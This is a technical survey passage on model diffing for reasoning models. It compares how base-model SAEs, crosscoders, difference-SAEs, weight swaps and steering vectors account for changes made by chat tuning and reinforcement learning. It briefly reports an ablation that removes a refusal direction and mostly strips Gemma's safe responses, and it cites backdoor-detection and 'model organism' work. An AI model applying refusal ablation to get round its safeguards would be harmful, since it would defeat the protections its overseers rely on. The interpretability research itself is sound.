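When a base dictionary works badly in a tuned model, a change in the text may contribute as much as the tuning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries on web text for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and measured how much of the activations' variance each dictionary left unexplained. Switching from web text to chat conversations, still in the base model, raised the unexplained share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added 2% to 3%. Most of the deterioration therefore came from the change in text.

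The Qwen2.5 models showed very little deterioration at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to large amounts of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, a good result for a Qwen pair is weaker evidence about tuning in general, because the base model had already learned from similar text. Many of the reasoning models in this literature, including ORZ-32B, start from Qwen2.5.

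A base dictionary might also work only because tuning barely changes the activations. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer). They divided the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the two models' activations. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The reconstruction was therefore closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so the dictionary must have captured part of the change. But the remaining error is large enough that the dictionary could still have missed something.

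*Feature Drift* tests one behaviour causally but contains no patching test on general text. In Gemma-2-2B's chat version, Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They rebuilt it from the base features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model. With 64 features, the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original. Removing the rebuilt direction still cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as effectively as removing the original. Adding it to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time.

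This reconstruction is poor by the geometric measure but complete by one of the behavioural measures, so a low similarity can't show that tuning created a refusal direction from nothing. If a reconstruction can miss most of a direction's squared length and still control a behaviour, another that misses only a small part might lack the part that matters for the behaviour.

There is less evidence on mathematical training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* applies a Mistral-7B dictionary to MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version tuned on maths problems, and finds that the standard measures stay within a reasonable range. The two models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. For a version of Gemma 2B tuned on Python code, the similarity to the base model was 0.67 and the dictionary worked much worse. However, that model had been chat-tuned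 before the code training, so the code training may not be responsible. The test text was the dictionary's own training data, where a maths model is unlikely to differ most from its base model.

Chopra (2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, that the apparent stability of the activations hides substantial changes in meaning. He tuned Gemma 3 1B IT on 2,000 examples from GSM8K and used a fixed dictionary to compare activations and feature strengths before and after. At layer 22, cosine similarity was 0.968 for the activations but only 0.708 for the feature strengths. The other tuning tasks produced similar drops. His starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the dictionary was not a base dictionary in the sense used here.

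Feature strengths can change much more than the activations the dictionary reconstructs from them. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Only the first is active before tuning, and only the second is active afterward, at the same strength. The cosine similarity between the feature strengths before and after tuning is then zero, while the similarity between the reconstructed activations, leaving out the constant vector, is 0.95. Large dictionaries contain many closely related features, and small shifts can push one of them below its threshold. Chopra did not measure the effect on the model's output, so his result could reflect either an important change or a swap between near-duplicate features.

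None of these tests inserts a base dictionary into a reasoning model while it processes its own chain of thought. Venhoff and colleagues used SAEs to sort reasoning steps into types, but they trained the SAEs on the tuned models' activations, averaged over each of 430,122 sentences. The design of Galichin and colleagues would suit the missing test. Running the base model and the reasoning model over the same chains of thought, with the same base dictionary, would show how much of any shortfall comes from the unfamiliar text.

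### Errors that come from the dictionary

SAEs leave errors even in the models they were trained on, and those errors don't behave like random noise. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The SAE reconstructions changed the predictions more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large in the residual stream.

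Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the random points made the SAE look worse than it was. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a step in an arbitrary direction mostly moves them in directions to which the model is insensitive. They replaced the random step with the difference between two artificial activations, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The resulting KL was generally closer to the SAE's, and nearly the same at layer 6, though the match varied between layers.

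Their result explains most of what was puzzling about SAE errors, but the errors still tend to affect the output about as much as steps along directions that real activations use. A researcher who assumes that the unexplained part of an activation is harmless noise will underestimate how much of the output gap comes from the dictionary.

The errors are also partly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted linear regressions to predict an SAE's error from its input activation, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The regressions predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Predictions of the error's size were better, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation in most cases. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

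SAE errors do not behave like independent noise. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs fail to learn large linear parts of the activation space. They also found that, in the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features did little to reduce the part of the error that a linear map could not predict. This part raised the loss in proportion to its size. If the trend continues, even a much larger base dictionary would leave an output gap in the base model, and tuning would not be needed to explain the same gap in a tuned model.

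They discarded the first 200 tokens of each 1,024-token passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. A dictionary may therefore score better on short excerpts than deep inside a reasoning model's long answers, even apart from any effect of tuning.

The errors can contain information that the model needs for a later step. The post *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines how Gemma-2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Deleting the SAE errors from the relevant circuit destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of features in the later middle layers fully repaired it. The errors may have held half-finished versions of those features. In a tuned model, the effect of the same deletion might be mistaken for the loss of a new ability when the dictionary had only failed to represent an intermediate step.

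A base dictionary can also miss a direction because of its training text. A dictionary trained on web pages is unlikely to learn features for refusals or for checking a proof, even if the base model represents both. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a dictionary trained on the base model with chat-focused text could approximate refusal directions. Before treating a missing direction as new, a researcher could train another dictionary on the base model's activations on text like the tuned model's answers.

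### What a successful reconstruction leaves open

Even a very good reconstruction may be weak evidence about the particular features in the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or with feature directions kept close to a random starting point. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance in real activations, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's output, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

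Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of those features. A base dictionary that reconstructs a tuned model's activations well may therefore be a flexible set of directions that would fit many models. Comparing it with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, inside the tuned model, would give some idea of how much the base features contribute to the reconstruction.

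The number of active features also matters because, as Gao and colleagues point out, reconstruction becomes trivial when that number approaches the number of entries in the activation. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct any activation with a single feature, because it would contain a direction for every possible activation. Good reconstruction is therefore informative only when the dictionary is limited in size and few features are active at once.

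Suppose that a base dictionary passes all these checks. It has then shown that base directions suffice to describe the tuned model's activations at that layer. The reconstruction is

$$\hat h = b+\sum_j f_j\!\left(h^{\text{tuned}}\right)d_j.$$

The directions $d_j$ come from the base model, but the base model does no computation in the test. The strengths $f_j$ come from $h^{\text{tuned}}$, which the tuned model's earlier layers compute, and the tuned model's later layers turn $\hat h$ into a prediction.

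A base model could have a direction for "this step is wrong" that becomes active when a text says so. If tuning then added a circuit that checks the algebra and writes its result along that direction, a base dictionary would reconstruct the activation perfectly, even though the base model cannot check algebra. The refusal experiment partly resembles this example. Galichin and colleagues also selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model, and only 5 of them were among the 64 selected in the chat model. Removing the direction built from the base model's selection left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it almost never caused a refusal. The chat model's selection also consisted entirely of base features, but activating them on the right requests required the chat model's computation.

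## Patching base activations and base weights into the tuned model

In a stricter test, a researcher patches the base model's activation at a middle layer into the tuned model, so the tuned model's upper layers run on the output of the base model's lower layers. If the predictions barely change, the changes tuning made below that layer matter little for the output. If the predictions change a lot, the researcher can add back parts of the difference between the two activations and see which parts restore the tuned model's predictions.

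Minder and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using layer 13 of 26. They took 512 user requests, let the chat model answer them and ran both models over the finished texts. The activation they patched in was

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S} f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}},$$

where $S$ is a set of features from a crosscoder. They then measured $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, with the patched model as $Q$ and the untouched chat model as $P$.

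With no features added, the chat model runs on base activations, and the resulting gap counts as 0% recovered. Adding back the entire difference between the chat and base activations restores the chat model's own activation, so the gap is zero and 100% is recovered. The 0% baseline is more realistic than zero ablation because it uses the base model's activations instead of zeros.

Every run, including the baseline, uses the chat model's upper layers, so the baseline is not the base model's own output. A recovered fraction from this test therefore covers only what tuning changed up to layer 13.

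### Crosscoders and difference-SAEs

A crosscoder reads the two models' activations together and computes one set of feature strengths from both:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,[h^{\text{base}};\,h^{\text{tuned}}]+b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

The semicolon means that one list of numbers follows the other, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds each activation with that model's own directions:

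$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}}=b^{\text{tuned}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}.$$

A difference-SAE is an ordinary SAE that takes $\Delta=h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}$ as input instead of the activations themselves. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares it with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 960 numbers in each activation. The crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers as input, twice the difference-SAE's 960.

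Subtraction only makes sense if the two models use the same coordinates, as a base model and its tuned version more or less do. Crosscoders don't require shared coordinates, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used them to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two models from different developers.

For a base model and its tuned version, however, the crosscoder has a weakness. Write $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{tuned}}$ for its errors on the two activations. Its squared error on the difference between them is

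$$\lVert\varepsilon^{\text{tuned}}-\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\rVert^2=\lVert\varepsilon^{\text{tuned}}\rVert^2+\lVert\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\rVert^2-2\,\varepsilon^{\text{tuned}}\!\cdot\varepsilon^{\text{base}}.$$

Crosscoder training reduces the first two terms and ignores the third. Suppose both activations have length 10, the difference between them has length 1, and the crosscoder makes an error of length 1 in reconstructing each one. It has captured 99% of each activation's squared length. But if the two errors are unrelated, the squared error on the difference is 2, twice what it would be if we guessed that tuning changed nothing.

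### How much of the gap each dictionary closes

To test everything a crosscoder has learned about the change, Minder and colleagues patched in

$$h^{\text{base}}+\left(\hat h^{\text{tuned}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\right).$$

This "full replacement" cut the KL by 59% over all tokens of the answers and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The second figure excludes token 1 to keep the comparison with another experiment fair. The same pattern held on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations that Gemma had not written.

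After full replacement, the remaining gap in nats is at least 1.6 times as large over the first nine tokens as over the whole answer, even though replacement closes a higher percentage of the gap in those first tokens. With base activations alone, the KL over the first nine tokens was more than three times the average over all tokens. Full replacement leaves 22% of the first figure and 41% of the second. A later section discusses such differences in long reasoning.

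Minder and colleagues then did the opposite, adding to the base activation only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had missed, which gives $\hat h^{\text{base}}+\varepsilon^{\text{tuned}}$. This closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction had over full answers, but less than half as much over the first nine tokens.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared the crosscoder with a difference-SAE at the same layer of the same two models. The crosscoder's reconstruction and its error each recovered 60% of the KL gap. The difference-SAE's reconstruction recovered 88%, and its error 30%. Dumas, Minder and Nanda also worked on the crosscoder paper, so the 60% is hardly an independent confirmation of the 59%.

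The difference-SAE did this while explaining 82% of the variance of its input, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model's activations. Dumas and colleagues suspect that the difference-SAE leaves out some of the difference between the two models that is noise and has no effect on behaviour. The result does not depend on a large dictionary. The paper's crosscoder had 73,728 features, but a difference-SAE with only 2,304, as many as there are numbers in the activation, explained 76% of the variance and still recovered 82% of the gap.

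In the comments below the post, the team also describes a crosscoder loss that includes the missing third term. A setting in this loss shifts the model between an ordinary crosscoder and something close to a difference-SAE. The team had not yet tried this loss.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The 60% shares for the reconstruction and the error sum to 120%, and the difference-SAE's shares sum to 118%. These totals can exceed 100% because KL is not a linear function of the activation, even though the two parts of the activation add up to the whole difference.

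Split the difference into the part $r$ that the dictionary reconstructs and the part $e$ that it misses, so that $\Delta=r+e$. Patching in $r$ leaves the activation a distance $e$ away from the tuned model's own, and patching in $e$ leaves it a distance $r$ away. KL is zero at the tuned model's activation and rises in every direction from there, so close to that point it grows with the square of the distance. If $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measures distance by its effect on the output, the recovered fractions are approximately

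$$R_r=1-\frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2},\qquad R_e=1-\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

Since $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2=\lVert r\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2+2\langle r,e\rangle$, their sum is

$$R_r+R_e=1+\frac{2\langle r,e\rangle}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2},$$

where $\langle r,e\rangle$ is positive if the two parts push the output the same way. The shares add up to 100% only if the parts act on the output independently. If they reinforce each other, the sum is higher, and if they partly cancel, it is lower. In the simplest case, $r$ and $e$ are two equal steps in the same direction. Either step alone covers half the distance and leaves a quarter of the KL, so each recovers 75% and the sum is 150%.

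The formula holds exactly only for small differences, and the gap between a base and a chat model may not be small. But however KL behaves, the share of the gap attributed to the error depends on whether it is added before or after the reconstruction. Starting from the base activation, adding the crosscoder's error closes 60 points of the gap if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the reconstruction. For the difference-SAE, the error closes 30 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes after.

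The crosscoder leaves about 40% of the gap open, but that isn't enough to show that the chat model contains something that features shared with the base model can't express. The crosscoder's error term closes as much of the gap as everything the crosscoder learned, and it may contain base-model features that the dictionary had no room for, features that tuning created, or both. The difference-SAE leaves only 12% open at the same layer, so about 28 of the 40 points came from the choice of dictionary. The last 12 may well have the same origin, because the full difference closes them by construction.

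A high recovered fraction doesn't show that base features suffice either. Both kinds of dictionary were trained on the chat model's activations, and the difference-SAE's directions describe only the change. A recovery of 88% means that a sparse set of directions can summarise most of what tuning did below layer 13, but not that the base model already used any of them.

### Shared features that look new

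Researchers have tried to settle it with the lengths of the crosscoder's base directions, but the L1 penalty in the first crosscoders makes many shared features look new. The penalty is

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\right),$$

where $\mu$ sets its weight. It goes wrong in two ways.

Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Take a concept that is present in both models along the same direction, with length 1 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, and hold the feature's strength at 1. If the crosscoder gives the base direction a length $s$, the loss for the base model is

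$$(0.3-s)^2+\mu s.$$

With $\mu=0.6$, this is smallest at $s=0$, whereas the same penalty only shortens the tuned model's direction from 1 to 0.7. The crosscoder's feature then has no base direction, although the base model has the concept at about a third of the strength. These numbers are invented, and real training also adjusts the feature strengths. The concept is still in the base model's activations, so it appears in the crosscoder's error on those activations.

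In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. If the concept has strength $\alpha$ in both models, a single shared feature adds a sparsity penalty of $\alpha(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert)$. A base-only feature and a tuned-only feature that are active together add $\alpha\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert$ and $\alpha\lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert$, which sum to the same penalty. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared feature. When training produces the pair, the tuned-only feature gets labeled "new" even though the base model also represents the concept.

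In the Gemma crosscoder, 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts. Minder and colleagues conclude that some concepts have the same direction in both models but are used in different situations. A norm of zero therefore doesn't show whether the base model lacks a direction or uses it in different situations.

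Latent scaling is their check for both faults ("latent" is another word for feature). It takes a feature that the crosscoder calls new and asks how well the feature's tuned direction explains the activations of each model. For model $m$, it finds the multiplier

$$\beta_j^{m}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}-h^{m}(x_i)\right\rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs over many text positions $x_i$. This is a regression with one unknown, so it has an exact solution. The ratio

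$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}}$$

is near 0 for a feature specific to the tuned model and near 1 for one that both models share equally.

For example, suppose a feature is either on or off, and its concept is either absent from an activation or present at a fixed strength. If the feature is on at 100 positions, and the concept is present at all of them in the tuned model and at 80 of them in the base model, then the ratio is $\nu=0.8$. If the concept is present at only 5 of them in the base model, then $\nu=0.05$.

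Minder and colleagues fit the same multiplier separately to two parts of the activation, the crosscoder's error and its reconstruction, to find out which fault occurred. A high ratio on the error indicates complete shrinkage, because the base reconstruction left out the concept. A high ratio on the reconstruction indicates latent decoupling, because other base features already capture the concept. They accept a feature as specific to the chat model if the ratio is below 0.2 on the error and below 0.5 on the reconstruction, though these cutoffs are conventions.

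They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK does not penalize long directions, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. A decoupled pair also uses up two of the fixed number of features, while a shared feature uses one. The table shows how many features each crosscoder labelled as new to the tuned model, and how many of those labels were false according to latent scaling (a ratio above 0.6).

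| Starting model and tuning | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat version, medical text | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

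Only the last row is about reasoning. Its starting model had already learned to reason through distillation, and Nvidia then trained it further with reinforcement learning to make Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. An L1 crosscoder would have attributed 59 features to that further training, 58 of them falsely.

The patching test confirms that the labels are better with BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues ranked features by how specific to the chat model they looked from their lengths, took the top 3,176 and added back either the upper or the lower half. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the lower half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead made them perform almost as well as the BatchTopK features.

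Reinforcement learning may have added directions despite the zeros in the table, because BatchTopK favors shared features. A shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a feature that lowers the loss by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. Features that capture small changes are therefore left out. When Minder and colleagues removed the bias by giving each model its own budget, they got more chat-only features, but more of them were decoupled.

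*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) measures how much gets lost on ten "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately trained to have a known quirk. A method succeeds on a model if it finds a feature that also produces the behaviour under steering. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five of the ten with 200 active features, and on four with 400. The paper's new design, which reserves part of the dictionary for features that the base and tuned models don't share, succeeded on all ten. A standard crosscoder's failure to find new features is therefore weak evidence that none exist, particularly after narrow training.

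### Exchanging a small subspace after reinforcement learning

Patching doesn't need a dictionary. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without explicit thinking. Reinforcement learning in the non-thinking mode made the model's answers more accurate, longer and more reflective. Replacing the trained model's activations with the original model's, in only a few dimensions related to the thinking mode, removed most of the accuracy gain. The reverse replacement gave the original model a considerable fraction of the gain.

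The first patching direction shows that the trained model needs the change in these dimensions, and the second shows that this change alone produces part of the improvement. Together they are stronger evidence than a high recovered KL, because the patch is small and its effect is measured in problems solved. However, the original model already had a thinking mode, so the result is about reusing earlier reasoning training and doesn't show what a pretrained base model can do.

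### Base weights inside the tuned model

Researchers can also swap the weights that produce the activations. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with layers of the chat model, a few at a time. Halfway through, the mixture began to follow instructions. When they asked who had trained it, its answer was ChatGPT and OpenAI. It gave the correct answer, Gemma and Google, only after they had replaced layers 20 to 25. They write that the chat layers presumably represented that the model was a chatbot, and the remaining base layers supplied the chatbot most familiar from web text. Combining two models can thus cause errors of its own, which also count towards the output gap.

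Hu and colleagues built their transcoder adapters on a mixture of this kind. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and their tuned model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They kept the tuned model's attention, embeddings and other weights, and put the base model's MLP into every layer. Beside each base MLP they placed an adapter $T_\ell$, so that layer $\ell$ computes

$$\hat h'_\ell=\hat h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}),\qquad \hat h_\ell=\hat h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell)+T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell).$$

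Each adapter has 8,192 features. It multiplies its input by one matrix, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only the adapters change in training, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. In the five versions that Hu and colleagues trained, an average of 0.1 to 10 features per layer were active on each token. SAEs and transcoders that reproduce a whole activation or a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 active features.

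The training objective combines the output KL with the squared error of the activations at every layer. It also includes a "bridging" term, which is the KL when the first layers of one model feed the remaining layers of the other. When Hu and colleagues left this term out, the activations stayed just as close to the tuned model's, but predictions from these mixed runs got worse.

They measured the top-1 error, which is 100% minus the top-1 agreement, over 5 million tokens that the tuned model had generated. They compared the adapters with a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline, called the hybrid, is the mixture without any adapter. The ceiling, which they call a skyline, is the hybrid after training all its MLP weights to match the tuned model's predictions, with no sparsity requirement.

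| Model | Top-1 error | Share of the hybrid's error removed | Share of the ceiling's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | – | – |
| Hybrid: base MLPs, the rest tuned | 28.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparsest adapter | 13.6% | 52% | 74.5% |
| Densest adapter | 9.2% | 68% | 96.5% |
| Ceiling: retrained MLPs | 8.5% | 70% | 100% |

For the densest adapter, the two fractions are

$$\frac{28.5-9.2}{28.5}\approx 68\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{28.5-9.2}{28.5-8.5}=96.5\%.$$

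Both fractions describe the same adapter making the same predictions. The first measures the distance to the tuned model, and about a third of the hybrid's error remains. The second measures how much the adapter loses when it is restricted to a few active features, which is almost nothing. Using the base model's 39.2% as the baseline instead of the hybrid's 28.5% would raise the first fraction from 68% to 77%.

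The 8.5% ceiling reflects the training rather than a limit on what MLPs of this size can do. Everything else in the hybrid already comes from the tuned model, so a perfect copy of the tuned MLPs would bring the error to zero. DeepSeek had tuned its model on 800,000 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, while Hu and colleagues trained on 50,000 samples from another model, QwQ-32B, and expected some shortfall for that reason. If the same cause holds back the adapters, then nearly all of the densest adapter's 9.2% is a training problem, and only 0.7 points are left for anything else. Without the ceiling for comparison, a reader could easily have attributed all of the 9.2% to computation that the adapters could not express.

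### From token errors to solved problems

Hu and colleagues also had the models generate their own answers to three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. Answers generated with the adapters were as long as the tuned model's, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to about 13,000 on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. The retrained MLPs fell short of the tuned model by a similar amount, so the training data is again the most likely reason for the remaining gap.

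Accuracy was only loosely related to top-1 error. The sparsest adapter made nearly one and a half times as many top-1 errors as the densest, and about 12% of its answers broke down into repetition, compared with about 3% for the densest. But the adapters differed much less in accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that answers tend to break down on hard problems, which neither version would have solved.

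Some of the changes tuning made to the text also have little to do with solving problems. Hu and colleagues identified 5,623 adapter features that either promote words such as "wait" or respond to fixed positions in the prompt. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME25. A reconstruction without these features would differ from the tuned model wherever the tuned model writes words such as "wait", but would solve the same share of problems on most of the tests.

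The hybrid, by contrast, had a top-1 error 10.7 points lower than the base model's, a reduction of 27%, but showed hardly any sign of reasoning. Its answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, it almost never wrote "wait", and it scored 56% on MATH500 and 5% on AIME25. Hu and colleagues tried to improve it by refitting its normalisation weights, which raised the average score over the four tests from 29.4% to 29.9%. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut the average score roughly in half.

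From this they conclude that the changes to attention and embeddings do not produce the reasoning behaviour by themselves, and the results support that. The results don't show that base MLPs can't take part in such reasoning, because the hybrid model is too damaged to test this. Nearly a third of its answers broke down into repetition (44% on AIME25), compared with 0.2% for the tuned model. The evaluation counted only the tokens before the repetition began, so some of the short answers are failed long ones. The base MLPs also received input from attention layers that had changed during tuning, which they had not been trained to work with.

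An exchange in the other direction gave even worse results. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025), Shao and Wu moved parts of the tuned model into the base model, using the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the same two models. With the tuned MLPs, the base model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems, and its output fell to the lowest level on their scale. Only the output projection, the last matrix in each attention block, improved the base model's reasoning when moved alone, and they infer that this matrix is crucial for reasoning. But the adapters of Hu and colleagues recover most of the accuracy gain by imitating the change in the MLPs, which by the same logic would be useless or harmful. Tuning adjusted attention and MLPs together, so a swap that separates them measures the mismatch between tuned and base parts as well as whatever the missing part contributed.

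## Steering the base model and counting recovered accuracy

Swapping weights between two models can damage the mixture, so a poor result may reflect nothing but the damage. Steering leaves all the base model's weights in place. A researcher adds vectors to the base model's activations while it writes and counts how many problems it then solves. Accuracy replaces KL in the recovered fraction:

$$R_{\text{acc}}=\frac{A_{\text{hybrid}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{tuned}}-A_{\text{base}}},$$

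where $A$ is the share of problems solved. The base model alone scores 0% and the tuned model 100%.

Venhoff and colleagues published the main example, a set of hybrids, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They call their method constructive model diffing because it builds the difference between two models from parts a person can interpret.

### How the hybrid is built

Venhoff and colleagues first had the tuned model answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. They then trained an SAE on the activations from its reasoning, averaged over each sentence. The SAE had only 5 to 50 features, compared with thousands in an ordinary one, and three were active per sentence, so in effect it sorted sentences into groups. Another language model read samples from each group and named it, using labels such as "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" or "Answer Declarations".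 For one tuned model, they trained the SAE five times from different random starts, and on average 93% of the groups matched between runs.

Next, to find where the base model departs from the tuned one, they had the tuned model answer 9,794 training questions and ran the base model over its answers. Wherever the base model's most probable token differed from the token in the answer, they recorded the position and used the SAE to label it with a kind of step.

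They then trained one vector $V_c$ for each kind of step $c$, along with a small network $\alpha$ that sets the strength. At position $p$, steering changes the base model's activation from $h_p$ to

$$h_p+\alpha(h_p,c)\,V_c.$$

Training adjusts the vectors and the strength network to make the tuned model's next token more probable at the recorded positions. The 10 vectors for ORZ-1.5B have 1,536 numbers each, or 15,360 in total. The strength network is much larger, with about 786,000 numbers in its first matrix alone, but it outputs only how far to push along a given vector.

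Results varied between training runs, so Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair. They kept the set with the highest recovered fraction on 788 questions that they hadn't used to train the vectors and didn't use in the final tests.

### Results for nine pairs

They tested the hybrids on GSM8K, MATH500 and another 1,000 problems from Hendrycks-MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 comes from. Each answer could be at most 2,048 tokens long. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and agreed closely with human graders. The table gives the recovered fractions, with the mean over the three tests added.

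| Tuned model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH | Mean | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distilled* | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | −1.9% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | −2.6% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| *Reinforcement learning* | | | | | |
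| ORZ-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 95.2% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 80.8% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 62.2% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 67.5% | 12.2% |
| *Both* | | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 19.9% | 22.7% |

In their abstract, Venhoff and colleagues summarise these results as roughly 76% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for supervised distillation. The 76% is the average of the twelve results for the four ORZ models. The four distilled models average only 8.5%. Their average rises to 10.7%, which rounds to 11%, only if QwQ-32B is included, even though its developers followed supervised training with reinforcement learning.

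An earlier abstract by Venhoff and colleagues counted five models as trained with reinforcement learning, which must have included QwQ-32B. With the final numbers, that grouping would give 65% and 8.5%. The contrast is large under either grouping, but reclassifying QwQ-32B changes the headline figure by 11 points.

The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most convincing, because three tuned models share Qwen2.5-32B as their base. On MATH500 the base model solves about 61% of problems and all three tuned models solve 96% to 98%, so the gap is nearly the same for each. Its size therefore can't explain why steering towards ORZ-32B raised the base model's score by 20.7 points, while steering towards either of the other two raised it by 5.4.

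Recovery rises with model size among the distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that this is because larger base models can already carry out more of the reasoning steps that distillation teaches. Among the ORZ models, however, recovery is lower at 7 and 32 billion parameters than at 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The larger ORZ models also improved more in training, which left much more accuracy for the vectors to recover. On MATH500, ORZ-0.5B gained 9 points over its base model and ORZ-32B gained 35.

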